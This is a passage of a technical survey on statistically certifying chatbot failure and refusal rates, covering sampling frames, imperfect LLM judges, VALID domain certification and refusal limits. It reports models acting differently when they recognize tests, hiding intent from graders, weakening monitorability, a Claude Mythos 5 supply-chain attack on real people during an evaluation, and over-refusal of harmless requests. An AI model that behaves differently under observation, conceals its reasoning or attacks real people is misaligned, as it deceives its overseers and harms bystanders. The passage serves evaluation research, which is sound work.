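The sampling frame is the list or log the tester samples from. Even a random sample from it provides no evidence about people outside it. OpenAI's replay study, for example, left out business customers, Temporary Chats and everyone who had not allowed their data to be used.

If 3,000 random prompts from the frame produce no failures but 5% of the traffic comes from outside it, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.1%, using the earlier allowance that counts all outside traffic as possible failures. More tests inside the frame could not lower this limit below 5%.

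A weaker assumption than full coverage is that each of the outsiders' prompts is at most ten times as common among them as in the frame. The limit on the failure rate is then 1% for their traffic and about 0.15% for all traffic. A company can usually count messages that it is not allowed to read, so it can measure the missing share. To check the factor of ten, it needs some prompts from the missing groups, perhaps from volunteers, who may be unusual. No frame includes future users, so the chosen family has to cover them.

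Public benchmarks can differ greatly from any sampling frame of real users. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none, so the sampling frame is weakest for attackers, the users who matter most in a test of refusals.

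### Using the same test more than once

The standard limit assumes that the developer chose the model before seeing the results. Choosing between versions of a model creates the same problem as choosing between system prompts. If a developer tests 20 versions on 3,000 prompts each, every version has a failure rate of 0.1%, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version has no failures in its test.

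*evalci* corrects for all the comparisons a tester made, including those left out of the report. To bound a failure rate, it may be more efficient to choose the best version on one set of prompts and then test only that version on 3,000 new ones. The result on the new prompts needs no correction because it played no part in the choice.

Retesting a model on the same prompts after a repair can make its failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts, and a test of 3,000 prompts finds 30 failures. The developer trains the model until it handles those 30 correctly, then repeats the test and finds no failures. If the model has learned only those 30 replies, its failure rate on new prompts is still about 1%, ten times the upper limit of 0.1% that the second test seems to support.

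Restarting the count after a repair therefore helps only if the prompts are new, and even then, more attempts make it more likely that some test will be clean by chance. If the repairs leave the failure rate at 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 fresh tests will be clean.

The developer can allow for this by dividing the 5% error probability between the attempts in advance, giving 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, the first attempt needs about 3,700 tests without a failure, and each later attempt needs about 700 more than the one before.

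Test prompts can also leak into a model's training data. The model may then have learned the right replies to them, so its results on those prompts are weak evidence of how it handles others. If a third of the 3,000 prompts leaked, and the leak was unrelated to their difficulty, the other 2,000 support a limit of 0.15%.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends keeping part of a benchmark private and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that developers can search for in training data. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold the test prompts. NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But an auditor who sends prompts through a developer's service reveals them to the developer,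 so even a private set may be safe to use only once.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts are a random sample from a stated population | The limit applies to no known population, and more tests don't remove the error | See whether someone else could draw a second sample by the same rule |
| The tests are independent | 3,000 prompts may provide only as much evidence as 300 | Count the templates, users and conversations, and estimate the correlation from tests with failures |
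| No hidden fault affects all the tests | A clean run is possible at any failure rate | Run a model that should fail through the same test |
| Each test starts from the same state | Earlier messages affect later results | Use new accounts, and count each conversation as one test |
| The sampling frame covers the users | The chatbot could fail on all the missing traffic | Compare the traffic in the frame with the total |
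| The results did not influence the choice of model | The best of 20 versions can pass by luck | Keep a record of every version and attempt, and test the final version on new prompts |
| The model has not seen the test prompts | It may pass only because it has learned the replies | Search the training data for canary strings, and compare results on old and new prompts |

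## Judge errors and models that behave differently under test

Even if the test prompts are a perfect random sample, the bound still depends on two assumptions: that the judge labels every reply correctly, and that the model fails on each prompt as often in use as it did in the test.

### What an imperfect judge reports

People can't read every reply in a large test, so the judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Let D be its detection rate, the share of real failures that it flags, and F its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable replies that it flags. If the true failure rate is R, the judge reports a rate of

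J = D · R + F · (1 − R).

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of acceptable replies. The measured rate is then about 1.09%, eleven times the true one. In a test of 3,000 prompts, the judge flags about 33 replies, and about 30 of those are acceptable.

A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards:

R = (J − F)/(D − F).

But an error of 0.05 percentage points in F shifts the answer by 0.056 points, more than half of the rate in question. People would have to label about 158,000 acceptable replies to estimate F that precisely (with two standard errors equal to 0.05 points). Without a judge, 3,000 human-labelled replies with no failures are enough to set an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate.

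It takes much less work to have people check only the replies the judge flags, about 33 in this example. This removes the false alarms, so confirmed failures occur at a rate of D · R. If people reject every flag in 3,000 tests, D · R is below 0.1%, so R is below 0.11%.

The developer still needs to measure D, using a set of replies that people have already identified as failures. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, D could plausibly be as low as 82%, and the limit on R becomes 0.15%. This splits the 5% error probability equally between the two estimates. A model that fails 0.1% of the time produces 100 failures in about 100,000 replies, so a tester would probably take the examples from a less safe model, whose failures may be easier to spot.

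AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked an automated monitor in a similar way when it counted models' attempts to cheat in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had found to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. A limit on the failure rate has to be an upper bound, so missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms.

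Human labels also contain errors. If people wrongly mark one in 1,000 acceptable replies as failures, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% appears to fail about 0.2% of the time.

### Tests that allow for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built the uncertainty about the judge into the test itself. People label a small set of replies, and the judge labels both that set and a much larger one. The small set provides estimates of D and F. To show that the true failure rate is below a limit b, the developer first converts b into the rate that the judge would report at that limit:

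J_b = F + (D − F) · b.

The model passes only if the rate reported for the large set is below J_b by a safety margin. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of

J_b(1 − J_b)/n + b² · D(1 − D)/n₁ + (1 − b)² · F(1 − F)/n₀,

where n is the number of replies in the large set, n₁ the number of human-labelled failures and n₀ the number of human-labelled acceptable replies. The terms allow for chance in the large set, error in D and error in F. With few human labels the margin is wide, and only a model far below the limit can pass.

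For rare failures, this test can need more human labels than a test with no judge. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, and its developer wants to use the judge from the earlier example to show that the rate is below 0.2%. Even with unlimited judge labels, people would have to label about 35,000 replies to give the model a 50% chance of passing, compared with about 4,600 if the test used human labels alone.

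Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps. In this example, a judge that catches 90% of failures is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.045%. The original judge, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would help show that a failure rate of 15% is below 25%.

Their experiments mostly involved failure rates of that size. In a simulation with a limit of 25%, they used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also tested small models that classify toxic comments, and the replies of Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot, to prompts from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. The test kept false passes to about the intended 5%. With a good judge, it also failed fewer safe models than a test using only the human labels.

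Prediction-powered inference, an existing method, usually did better still. It corrects the judge's average error without estimating D and F separately. But no method came close to the performance of a version of the test that used the judge's true error rates, so having to estimate those rates removes much of the judge's potential benefit.

The guarantee assumes that both sets are independent random samples from the same distribution, that the human labels are correct, and that the developer chose the judge using other data. It also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise when failures are rare. Suppose the human-labelled set contains five failures and the judge catches them all. The estimate of D is then 100%, and its term in the margin is zero. But a judge that catches only 55% of failures would catch all five about 5% of the time.

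Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper-Pearson limits for such cases. A developer could calculate an upper limit for J and lower limits for D and F, splitting the 5% error probability among the three. Putting these limits into the formula for R gives a valid but often loose limit.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two sets of labels for constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the values of R, D and F that best explain all the labels together, but allows D and F to vary only within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This makes the estimate of R less variable but slightly biased.

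The constraints reduced the average squared error on toxic comments and SafeRLHF by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all replies alike. A version that groups replies by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when human labels were scarce.

The result is a better estimate of the failure rate, but it is not an upper limit. The ranges for D and F are 75% intervals, so each has about a one in four chance of missing the true value. Shen and colleagues prove that if D and F are fixed at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays biased however much data the developer collects. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an error in F causes 999 times as much bias as an equal error in D, and overestimating F makes the model look safer than it is.

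An earlier version of the work, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, took the ranges from outside knowledge of the judge. This reduces the need for human labels only if error rates measured elsewhere still apply.

### The same judge on different prompts

The judge's error rates are averages over replies, so they can change with the population, just as the failure rate does. Suppose a judge flags 5% of acceptable replies to medical questions and 0.5% of other acceptable replies. If 30% of the human-labelled replies are medical, the false-alarm rate F is about 1.85%. If only 10% of real traffic is medical, F is about 0.95% on that traffic. The judge would then flag about 1.4% of replies from a chatbot that fails on 0.5% of real prompts. Subtracting the old false-alarm rate of 1.85% gives a negative number, and the developer would conclude that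 the chatbot almost never fails.

Real judges do seem to be inconsistent. Feng and colleagues cite evaluations in which judges diverged from human judgements when the data changed or someone tried to fool them. In the guard-model experiment described earlier, rewording a refusal could move its safety score across almost the whole scale.

A density-ratio limit mostly avoids this problem, because the judge labels only replies to the test prompts. If b is a valid limit for the test distribution, G · b is valid for the other populations in the family, however badly the judge would label replies to their prompts. The human labels used to measure D and F must also come from replies to the test prompts. A developer who uses a judge to monitor live traffic needs people to label a fresh sample of that traffic.

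A judge's detection rate can also fall when the developer releases a new model, so a judge that caught 90% of last year's failures may catch fewer of this year's. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that graders often detect deception by reading the model's reasoning, and that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

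The judge's instructions also affect its error rates. Feng and colleagues found that combining several prompts for the judge gave a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms than a single prompt, so the developer should measure D and F again after any change to the instructions.

### Recognizing a test

Even with perfect labels, the test measures q(x) only under test conditions. A model that can tell tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, might fail at different rates in the two.

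The OpenAI study measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use, using real conversations, replayed ones and six groups of traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the finished runs and classified each as a test or real use. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for behaviour such as scheming or cheating) and for reasoning about how its work would be checked.

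| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers how its work is checked | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

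These numbers matter most for a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. Suppose such a model recognizes tests as often as the classifier did. In 3,000 runs of the least recognizable traditional test, it would fail to recognize about 33. If it passes all 33, the 95% upper limit is 8.7% for its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test. With 3,000 replayed prompts, about 2,850 would go unrecognized, and the limit, again with no failures, would be 0.11%.

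Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, because the tests and measures differ. A figure from one test also cannot show how often the model suspects it is being tested when it is talking to a real user.

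### Acting differently in a test

A model can recognize a test and still behave as usual. The classifier identified 99.9% of GPT-5.2's runs on AIME, a mathematics competition, but q(x) stays the same if a model solves a problem the same way whether or not it is being tested.

A developer can include a change in behaviour in the limit. Let k be the number of times higher the failure rate on the test prompts would be if the model took them for real use. Then

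R(Q) ≤ k · G · b.

With b = 0.1%, a density ratio of up to 10 and k = 3, the limit is 3%. Ordinary test results cannot be used to estimate k, and if the model fails only when it does not detect that it is being observed, k has no upper limit.

To estimate k, a tester could run the same prompts twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once disguised as real use. If each run produced 30 failures in 30,000 prompts, the tester could be 95% confident that k is below about 1.6. Each run would need ten times as many prompts as the original test, and the disguise would have to work on the model.

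Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of a test appears to influence its choices, which is closer to measuring behaviour than counting how often the model suspects a test. Investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without those estimates, the 43% can't be converted into a value for k.

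A model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, so it is not obvious which way testing shifts its behaviour. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had no part in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

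A failure should still count if the model believed it was in a test, because the model could believe the same thing in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 mistook about one in twenty ordinary conversations for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence.

A model's written comments about tests are an unreliable guide to either problem. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case in which Anthropic's Mythos acted on its awareness of a test without showing that awareness in its written reasoning. Changes in wording can also affect the number of such comments. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how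 the model reasons about tests.

### Changes to the deployed system

The failure probability can also change if the company runs the model differently after the test. For example, the company may change the temperature or use quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how such changes affect conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. An answer enters the set if its probability meets a threshold, which is chosen using labelled examples so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

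They tested eight small language models on four sets of questions in twelve configurations, combining three levels of precision with four temperatures. One comparison used MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same configuration, but only 63.9% on average when it came from one of the others. In the worst case the figure was 50.8%, which means that five times as many sets lacked the right answer, although the questions and the trained models were the same.

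Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and prefers the wrong one by three to one at a temperature of 2. The right answer has a probability of 25%, so a threshold of 10% keeps it in the set. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises those odds to the fourth power, to 81 to one. The right answer's probability falls to 1.2%, so the same threshold excludes it.

The failures were concentrated at low temperatures, and low precision made them worse. In some combinations of model and dataset, a mismatch did little harm or even made the sets contain the right answer more often than intended. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction when settings change. The experiment also didn't measure refusals, so the drop from 90% to 51% is not an estimate of a chatbot's failure rate.

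Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating separately for every configuration and using the most cautious threshold. This keeps the 90% guarantee in each configuration, though it makes the answer sets larger. A developer can set a limit on failures in the same way, with configurations in place of request classes. If each of twelve configurations passes all 3,000 of its tests, 36,000 in total, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1% in all twelve.

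The guarantee covers only the listed configurations, and a chatbot has many other settings, including its system prompt, content filters and search tools. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, changing only the prompt template raised a model's error rate to twice the allowed level. A tester who can't list every combination can send the prompts through the live service from an ordinary account. The results apply to the service as it was that day, so the company has to repeat the test after changing the service.

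## Certificates for chosen prompt distributions and for every prompt

Some certificates for language models do not require estimating the user population. One kind bounds the average failure rate under a distribution of prompts that the tester defines. The other bounds the probability of a given reply for every possible prompt.

When the prompt distribution is artificial, the tester knows how the prompts are generated and can draw as many independent ones as the budget allows. This satisfies the sampling assumptions that are hard to meet with real users.

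### Certifying risk in conversation

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) defined distributions over whole conversations. They took 68 dangerous requests from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological threats and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, they had language models write related but less harmful questions, and kept 100. These questions form a graph in which two questions are linked if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical.

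A test conversation consists of five different questions from one graph. The researchers chose them in four ways:

- at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak to each question
- along a path of linked questions
- along a path that ends close to the dangerous request
- along a path where each step depends on whether the model refused the previous question

For every request and method, they sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any of the five replies revealed the dangerous information. Each conversation counts as one test, and the Clopper-Pearson method gave a 95% interval for the failure rate. The table shows the median interval across requests for the first and last methods. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

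| Model | Chemical and biological, random | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, random | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
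| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Wang and colleagues wanted to expose risk, so they emphasise the lower limits, such as 72.1% for DeepSeek-R1. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs the upper limits. With 50 conversations, the upper limit can't fall below 7.1%, even if none fails. The 95% confidence also applies to each of the 1,632 intervals separately, so about 80 could miss the true rate.

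The intervals depend heavily on the choice of distribution. For DeepSeek-R1 on chemical and biological requests, the two intervals in the table don't overlap. Longer conversations also raised the intervals for Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. The adaptive method imitates only a user who reacts to refusals by following that particular rule.

The researchers compared their certificates with a simpler test that sent each of the 100 questions separately. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit exceeded the failure rate in that test by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. Part of the gap arises because the certificates cover conversations with five replies, and a conversation fails if any reply does. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of failing, the conversation would have a 41% chance of failing. When the researchers instead compared the certificates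 with a test that used fixed conversations of five questions, the lower limit exceeded that test's failure rate by more than five points in only 22 of the 160 cases.

### Certifying bias

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same statistics to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Each test puts the same randomly generated text in front of every prompt in a set, and a detector checks whether the replies treat the groups differently.

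GPT-4's replies to a set of prompts about professions were unbiased 99.8% of the time when no text was added to the prompts. With random mixtures of jailbreaks added, the average interval for the probability of unbiased replies was 80–96% for GPT-4 and 22–42% for Mistral-7B. The bias detector agreed with people in only 76% of cases, so these intervals may differ considerably from what human judges would find. A model that refuses every prompt in a set also counts as unbiased.

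### From an artificial distribution to real users

If a model passes all 50 of its test conversations, the certificate gives an upper limit of 7.1% on its failure rate in conversations drawn by the same rule from the same 100 questions. It gives no limit for conversations in which people write their own questions, because the test could not have drawn those conversations.

If a certificate puts a lower limit of 72% on the average failure rate, some conversation fails at least 72% of the time. Anyone could send that conversation, though we can't tell from the certificate how many people will. An upper limit on the average doesn't rule out prompts that always fail.

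To apply the upper limit to users, the developer needs separate evidence about how users' conversations relate to the artificial ones. For example, if no conversation were more than ten times as common among users as in the test, the model's failure rate with users would be at most 71%.

Some recent papers state this restriction. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) warns that a change in the users, the mix of attacks or the judge can invalidate its certificate. The certificate also does not cover adaptive attackers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) assumes that the prompt distribution and the model's weights, system prompt and method of choosing words stay the same after certification.

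One response is to make certificates easy to recalculate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining prompt distributions and drawing independent samples from them, and uses it to express the conversation tests in a form that others can modify. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whoever adopts a model could recalculate its certificate using the prompts they will serve.

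BEAVER also replaces repeated sampling of replies with a calculation. For one prompt, it explores the most likely beginnings of a reply first, checks the replies it completes, and adds up their probabilities. The unexplored probability could belong to good or bad replies, which gives lower and upper bounds on q(x) with no sampling error.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of a bad reply is above 10%, and safe otherwise. Using 300 adversarial prompts per task, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution were risky for each of five models. This is a lower limit because undecided prompts count as not risky, whereas an upper limit requires counting them as risky. In their test for toxic language, BEAVER certified 142 of 300 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B, so the 95% upper limit on the share of risky prompts is about 58%. BEAVER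 needs access to the model's word probabilities, and the replies in these tests were at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also works on single prompts. It steers the model towards harmful replies to get a better lower bound on their probability. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but it cannot show that the model is safe.

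### How VALID covers every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, an algorithm for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. VALID pairs a general language model with a small guide model trained from scratch on permitted text only. The guide gives forbidden text a very low probability because its training data contained nothing similar.

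For a prompt x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The general model drafts a reply, y. Let L(y|x) be its probability of drafting exactly that reply.
2. The guide calculates G(y), its own probability of producing the same text. It never sees the prompt.
3. The system sends the reply if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a setting chosen by the developer. A lower k is stricter.
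4. If the reply fails this check, the general model drafts another. After T failed drafts, the system declines to answer.

This gives a bound for every prompt:

probability of sending y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

If L(y|x), the chance that a single draft is y, is above the limit in step 3, the system never sends y. Otherwise, each draft has at most that limit as its chance of being y, so the chance that the system sends y after up to T drafts is at most T times the limit.

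Suppose a forbidden reply is ten tokens long and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, so G(y) is 10^−30. With 2^k set to 100 and only one draft, the bound is 10^−10. If a jailbreak makes the general model draft this reply with 10% probability, the system blocks it every time. If another prompt lowers the probability to 10^−11, the reply passes the check, but the model drafts it only once in 100 billion attempts. An attacker can therefore get the reply through only by making the general model less likely to write it.

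The right side of the bound does not contain x, so the bound holds for an average over any population of users. It needs no test sample and has no confidence level. It covers adaptive users too, because the earlier conversation is part of x. For someone who makes a million attempts, the chance of at least one failure is at most a million times the bound, or 0.01% in this example. However, the check must use the general model's actual drafting probabilities, so changing the temperature without updating the check would invalidate the proof.

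### One reply at a time

The bound applies to one exact reply, whereas a failure rate counts all unacceptable replies. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the bounds for all forbidden replies is intractable, because the number of such replies grows exponentially with length. If a dangerous answer has 50 places where either of two words would do, it has about 10^15 versions. Even if the probability of each version is at most 10^−10, the chatbot could still give some version of the answer every time.

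A domain certificate is the highest bound for any forbidden reply. The developer estimates it from a finite sample of forbidden replies, which must be representative, but no longer needs a representative sample of prompts.

For example, they recommend a certificate of about 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. That is enough for one particular reply, but the chance of producing any of 1,000 forbidden replies could be up to 1,000 times higher.

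A simpler version of the rule would bound the total. Suppose step 3 used a fixed limit, K, instead of 2^(kN). Adding up over all forbidden replies would then give

failure rate on every prompt ≤ T · K · (the guide's own failure rate).

This limits the density ratio over replies instead of prompts. With one draft, K = 100 and a guide that produces forbidden text once in 100,000 replies, the failure rate would be at most 0.1% on every prompt.

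A fixed limit rejects long replies, even good ones. If the general model gives every token of a good reply twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio for a 100-token reply is 2^100, or about 10^30. The length allowance lets such replies through, but the guide's failure rate would then have to be below 10^−33 to give a total of 0.1%, and no feasible test could show that.

### The cost in good answers

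The medical experiment used Llama-3-8B as the general model and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden replies were SQuAD answers about other subjects. Similar experiments used Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. In all three experiments, with k set to reject 10% of good text, the bound was below 10^−10 for 95% of forbidden samples.

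That number is less impressive for long replies, because any exact long text is improbable. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 70%, has a total probability of about 3 × 10^−16, even though each token is the model's most likely choice. Emde and colleagues therefore also compared each bound with the general model's probability of writing the same text after an ordinary prompt. In the medical experiment, the bound was at least a million times lower for 99% of the forbidden samples.

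In the medical setting, a certificate of 10^−5 required rejecting 15% of good answers. Allowing more drafts can reduce these rejections, and the bound rises only in proportion to the number of drafts, T.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, retested VALID with off-topic conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M as the forbidden replies. VALID rejected more than half of the good medical answers at every setting that gave a bound below 1. They propose using Llama-3.2-1B, which already has general language ability, as the guide and training it on 20,000 medical and 20,000 non-medical replies. Of their two best versions, one learns to raise the probability of medical text and lower that of other text, and the other is a classifier that scores how medical a reply looks.

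The table shows results on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. A question counts as correct only if the general model chooses the right option and the system accepts the benchmark's written answer.

| Guide | No certificate | Certificate of 10^−5 | Certificate of 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original results | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, retest | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained, with adjusted text probabilities | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
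| Pretrained classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two VALID results may differ because a certificate depends on the least favourable reply in the forbidden collection. With a more varied collection, the developer may need a stricter k, which rejects more good answers.

The classifier's score can replace the guide's text probability in the proof for a single reply, because that proof works with any positive score that doesn't depend on the prompt. But classifier scores need not add up to 1 over all possible replies, as text probabilities do, so even a fixed limit K would not give a useful bound on the total.

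### Harmful replies that resemble permitted ones

Guides recognise off-topic text relatively easily, so Zhang and colleagues created a harder test. They reversed the correct answers to medical questions and had a model write convincing explanations for the false ones. They then measured how often each guide ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one. The original VALID guide did so for 80% of pairs, Llama-3.2-1B without extra training for 84%, and the classifier for 92%. On the off-topic LMSYS conversations, VALID had scored 97% and the classifier 99.9%.

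Another test used 100 mathematics problems written as medical stories. VALID could not give a meaningful bound without rejecting about 30% of genuine medical answers, whereas the classifier separated the two groups perfectly. A better guide can therefore recognise some disguised text, but false medical claims remained difficult for all the guides.

This follows from the formula, which assigns the same bound to a harmful reply and a permitted one if they have the same length and the same probability under the guide. No choice of k can therefore restrict one without restricting the other. Emde and colleagues say that VALID is probably capable of "shushing" a model but not of aligning it.

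Some replies are harmful only in response to certain prompts. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot can properly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a report, but the same reply is bad advice about how often to shower. The guide can't distinguish the two cases because it receives only the reply. If it also received the prompt, the user would control part of its input, and the same bound would no longer hold for every prompt.

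## Whether a chatbot's refusals could be certified

VALID suits a chatbot with a narrow purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has to explain how nerve agents affect the body but refuse to explain how to make them, so its developer would have to certify its refusals by testing them. The result depends heavily on which failures the developer counts.

### Failures per message and per harmful request

A harmful request here means one the chatbot should refuse. If 0.1% of messages are harmful requests and the chatbot answers 5% of them, it fails on 5 of every 100,000 messages. If harmful requests rise to 2% of messages, it fails on 100 of every 100,000, although it treats each request as before.

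A low failure rate per message can also be weak evidence that a chatbot refuses harmful requests. If only 0.1% of messages are harmful requests, a chatbot that never refuses fails on just 0.1% of messages.

The failure rate per harmful request is 5% in both cases, which makes it the better rate to certify. It still depends on which harmful requests people send, but the developer doesn't have to predict how many people will send them. Testing is also easier, because a random sample of 3 million messages would contain only about 3,000 harmful requests. Anyone who knows the traffic can convert the rate into a number of failures. At a billion messages a day, 0.1% of them harmful, a limit of 0.1% per harmful request allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

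The developer also needs a rule for what counts as a failure, because a reply can condemn a crime and still give usable instructions for it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a failure. When nine reviewers scored 40 replies this way, the reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the reliability of the two separate scores was only 0.54 and 0.63. Disagreement between reviewers matters most when a test allows no failures, because one disputed reply can then decide the result.

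### Wrongful refusals

A chatbot that refuses everything never fails on a harmful request. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. A certificate can address this more directly by also limiting wrongful refusals, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refuses. Even a 1% rate would affect 999 of every 100,000 messages in the first example, about 200 times the number of harmful requests the chatbot answers.

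A limit on how often a chatbot wrongly refuses harmless requests is easy to test. If it refuses no more than 20 of 3,000 harmless requests drawn from ordinary traffic, the developer can claim a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. Ordinary traffic contains few harmless requests that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, so these need a separate test. If the chatbot refuses no more than 20 of 300 such requests, the developer can claim a limit of 10% for them at the same confidence.

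Adding limits to a certificate doesn't lower its confidence level if the developer sets them in advance and issues the certificate only when the chatbot passes every test. If the chatbot actually exceeds one of the limits, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and so of getting the certificate.

### The number of tests

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, sorts harmful requests into 12 classes, such as violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% for every mix of these classes, a developer needs to run about 3,000 tests per class, or 36,000 in all, with no failures. If no class can make up more than 30% of harmful requests, about 900 tests per class, or 10,800 in all, are enough.

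The saving depends on a ceiling on any one class's share of harmful requests. That ceiling would be hard to defend, because a developer is likely to know these shares less well than shares of ordinary traffic. If harmful requests are 0.1% of messages, a few thousand people asking about the same weapon after a news report could push one class well above 30% of harmful requests for a week. The larger test therefore seems safer.

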